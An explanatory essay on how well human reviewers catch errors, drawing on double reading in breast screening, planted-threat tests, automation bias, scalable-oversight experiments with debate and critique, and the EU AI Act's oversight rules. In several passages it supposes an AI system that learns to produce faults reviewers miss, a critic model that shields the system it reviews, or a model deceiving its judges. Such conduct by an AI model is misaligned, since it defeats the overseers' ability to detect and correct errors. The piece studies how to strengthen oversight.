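Breast screening provides some of the best data on second reviewers. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray), and a third decides when they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the United States, one reader normally reviews each mammogram.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's decisions. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, an increase of 13 percent. The second reader also called back 612 more women for further tests, about 7.5 for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 for each cancer the first reader found. In a larger set of 7,055 cancers, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that 8.9 percent were caught only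 by the second reader. The invasive cancers among these averaged 14.2 millimetres, compared with 16.7 for the others.

These figures leave out the cancers that both readers missed. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* includes them and reports that one radiologist caught 63.9 percent of cancers and a pair caught 68.6 percent. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 87 percent. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.8 for the actual result.

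Much of that correlation comes from cancers that leave no visible sign on the mammogram, not from the readers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined 119 mammograms of women in a Swiss programme whose cancers were found between screenings. Even in hindsight, radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31 percent of them. If the same share applied to the cancers that the pairs missed, one reader would have missed about 18 percent of the visible cancers and a pair about 12 percent, which still implies a correlation of about 0.6. This estimate is rough because it mixes two screening programmes. The second readers were also not fully blinded to the first reader's decisions, which may have made their errors look more alike.

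In that study, second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers had missed. Two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of them. A second reviewer with different training may therefore help more than another with the same training.

Reviewers also lose some independence when they can see each other's decisions. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. When the first reader had called a woman back, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. Blinding the second reader reduced the odds of a recall by about 8 percent, with no clear change in the number of cancers found, so the influence mainly produced false alarms. Fewer cases also went to the third reader when the decision was visible, because the first two appeared to agree.

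The rule for combining decisions also affects false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless outputs, independently, and either can block an output, together they will block almost 10 percent of harmless outputs. Requiring both to flag an output would cut false alarms to 0.25 percent but let through every problem that either reviewer missed. Sending disagreements to a third person is a compromise, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that it reduces recalls and finds more cancers than a single reader does. But problems that both reviewers miss because of a shared blind spot never reach the third person.

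### Planted tests

A developer can estimate how much reviewers miss by planting known problems in what they review. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, the software reveals the planted picture and records whether the screener caught it. The hospital study that slipped mammograms with cancer into routine screening used the same kind of test.

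Planted tests also make problems more common, which should make reviewers more willing to flag them, but the increase is often small. If one output in 1,000 is really harmful and a developer adds a planted problem for every 50 outputs, prevalence rises from 0.1 to about 2 percent. In the experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, people who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31 percent of targets at 2 percent prevalence.

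Another option is to give reviewers short bursts of frequent targets. In experiments reported in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses at a target prevalence of 1 to 2 percent, and most failed. Interrupting the search with brief retraining periods, which had frequent targets and feedback after each answer, did reduce misses. People kept the better criterion for deciding whether a target was present after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

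In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tried this with 125 newly trained airport security officers, as part of their final assessment. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5 percent of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got full feedback. The fifth had the same conditions as the first three. The officers caught more threats in the fifth block than in the first three, and were more willing to flag bags. But they had also had the most practice by then, which may explain some of the change. They knew they were being assessed, and the experiment did not track them over months of ordinary work.

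A burst changes the criterion more than it improves perception, so it also increases false alarms. The reviewer described earlier has a sensitivity of 2.0 and a criterion that has risen by 0.7 because problems are rare. Among 1,000 outputs, ten of them harmful, this reviewer misses 3.8 harmful ones and flags 44 harmless ones. If a burst brought the criterion halfway back, the reviewer would miss 2.6 harmful outputs and flag 88 harmless ones. That is about 37 more false alarms for each additional harmful output caught.

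A small number of planted tests also gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who catches all of 100 planted problems could still have a miss rate of about 3 percent, because someone with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. If the 100 tests are split evenly among 20 kinds of problem, a reviewer who misses half of one kind will still catch all five tests of that kind about 3 percent of the time.

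More tests would solve that difficulty, but they wouldn't reveal a weakness that the test's makers don't know about. Suppose reviewers miss 5 percent of planted problems and of real problems like them, but a fifth of real problems are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and reviewers miss 90 percent of those. The test will show a miss rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 22 percent. If the system learns to produce only the unknown kind, the true rate will rise to 90 percent and the test will still show 5 percent. Feedback may widen the gap between the measured and true rates by teaching reviewers to look for whatever the test contains.

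Test makers could search for unknown weaknesses themselves, for instance by optimizing images against robust models and planting the ones that mislead people. This would add only errors that such models can help find, so the test would still leave out weaknesses like people's tendency to overlook oversized toothbrushes.

### AI assistance in breast screening

Software may help more than a second person if it makes different mistakes. The strongest evidence that it can help comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

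*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial's main outcome, cancers that surfaced between screenings or within two years of the last one, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support could have reduced or increased the rate, but any increase was probably below the trial's 20 percent limit. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading without AI. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

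*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced their reading work by 44 percent. If AI support had found the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 without preventing any from surfacing later, sensitivity would still have risen to 78 percent (6.4 out of 8.16). About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity could therefore come from cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Some of these would have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper describes a real benefit as more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

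For most women, one radiologist with software did at least as well as two radiologists, which is encouraging for oversight. The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. It also involved no adversary, since nothing selects tumours for their ability to get past the software and the person using it, whereas training can select an AI system's outputs in that way. A larger trial, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

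### When the software is wrong

A trial's average can hide what happens when the software is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues examined those cases in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

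| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These errors would barely lower an overall score. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, an inexperienced radiologist with these rates would be right on 77 percent of mammograms, only 3 points lower than with a perfect system.

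Shared software can also undo the benefit of a second reader, because seeing the same suggestion makes the two readers' errors correlated. If two inexperienced radiologists see the same suggestion and otherwise err independently, they will both be wrong on about 4 percent of mammograms when the suggestion is right and about 64 percent when it is wrong.

One solution is to hide the software's result from reviewers until they have given their own opinions. *AI software as a third reader* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A high score from the software sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could therefore add cases for discussion, but its result couldn't dissuade either radiologist from flagging one.

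Image-reading assistants can also be misled by images that look normal to the reviewer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report attacks that succeeded 22 to 100 percent of the time across six commercial models.

### Checking an answer one already believes

Reviewers of advanced AI systems will often have to judge answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods to help people judge systems more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, tested simple versions of these methods in two experiments. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The participants had a reason to believe the AI, because the researchers told them it was usually, but not always,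 correct.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. By design, the model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four questions. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after the conversation. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time.

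Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others. The planned analysis found no significant benefit overall. In an exploratory analysis, the people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. This case matters most for oversight, but the finding needs to be replicated because the researchers had not planned to test it.

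Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by asking several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

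The second experiment gave people better conditions. The 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each, they read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half were also given a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

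Someone who weighs evidence well can become more confident in a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers shouldn't rise. Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, all of them true if the answer is right and one of them false if it is wrong. A reader who is 75 percent confident in the answer checks three claims at random. If the answer is wrong, all three claims will be true 70 percent of the time, and the reader's confidence should then rise to 81 percent. Otherwise the reader finds the false claim and rejects the answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to 57 percent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the explanation as support for its conclusion. Confidence may also have risen because some of the sources people found online contained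 the same mistake as the AI.

Ten other people answered the questions with web searches but no AI and also averaged 73 percent. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for those who saw only the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help. A group of ten is too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern is consistent with the AI's answer moving both good and bad researchers closer to its own accuracy. If so, a team of reviewers who all start from the same AI answer would have fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

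An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with people working with a model doing better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They think participants may have done well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models come to know nearly everything their reviewers know.

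### Debate and critique

An AI system can also show a reviewer where to look. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an output and the reviewer checks them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Pointing out the weakest step in the other's argument helps a copy win, so the judge can examine one disputed step instead of the whole answer.

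Suppose a reviewer has time to examine ten lines of a 200-line program, and recognizes the one faulty line 80 percent of the time when they look at it. If they choose lines at random, they will catch the fault 4 percent of the time. If an AI critic lists ten suspicious lines, and the list includes the faulty one 60 percent of the time, they will catch it 48 percent of the time. But a reviewer who checks only the listed lines will miss any fault the critic leaves out. A critic that shared the weaknesses of the system that wrote the program, or was trying to protect that system, could fill the list with harmless lines.

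Studies of people working with AI assistance have had mixed results. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people working with a critic model caught about as many bugs in code as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The list of questions in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues was a weaker kind of critique. For a Lojban translation, for example, it included a suggestion to look up the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may be why the list did not help.

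Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 up to 10 percent more accurately after reading a debate between two AI systems arguing opposite sides than after consulting one system. People who began with mainstream views improved more than sceptics did. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which the two arguments amounted to a single round of debate, showed no clear overall gain.

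Part of the difference may come from what researchers compare debate with. In several earlier experiments, the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. A real assistant gives its best answer and is usually right, so it is a much harder baseline to beat. As of mid-2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that was free to choose its own answer.

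None of these experiments tested errors of perception. Pointing should help with problems that people recognize once they look, such as the gorilla or the giant toothbrush. It would help less with the checker shadow, where a judge who looks at both tiles will side with the debater who says they are different. The other debater would have to propose a check that doesn't depend on how the tiles look.

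### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these concerns by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

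These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

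Article 14 doesn't require providers to test reviewers' perception or show that overseers notice the errors they are supposed to catch, and it sets no maximum miss rate. Awareness is also a weak safeguard. Knowing about the checker shadow illusion does not dispel it, and the participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues knew that the AI was sometimes wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness duty hard to enforce and argues that its focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

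The article does require a second reviewer in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's decision. In the English screening data, this affected how often readers agreed.

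Technical standards could still add a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have been told about automation bias. This would be cheap but might certify oversight that doesn't work. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This takes more money and expertise, and may have to be repeated for each setting or after each update. The 2026 regulation also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements. If the guidelines or standards call for measured detection rates, the result will depend on who chooses the faulty outputs and whether any were optimized to get past a reviewer.
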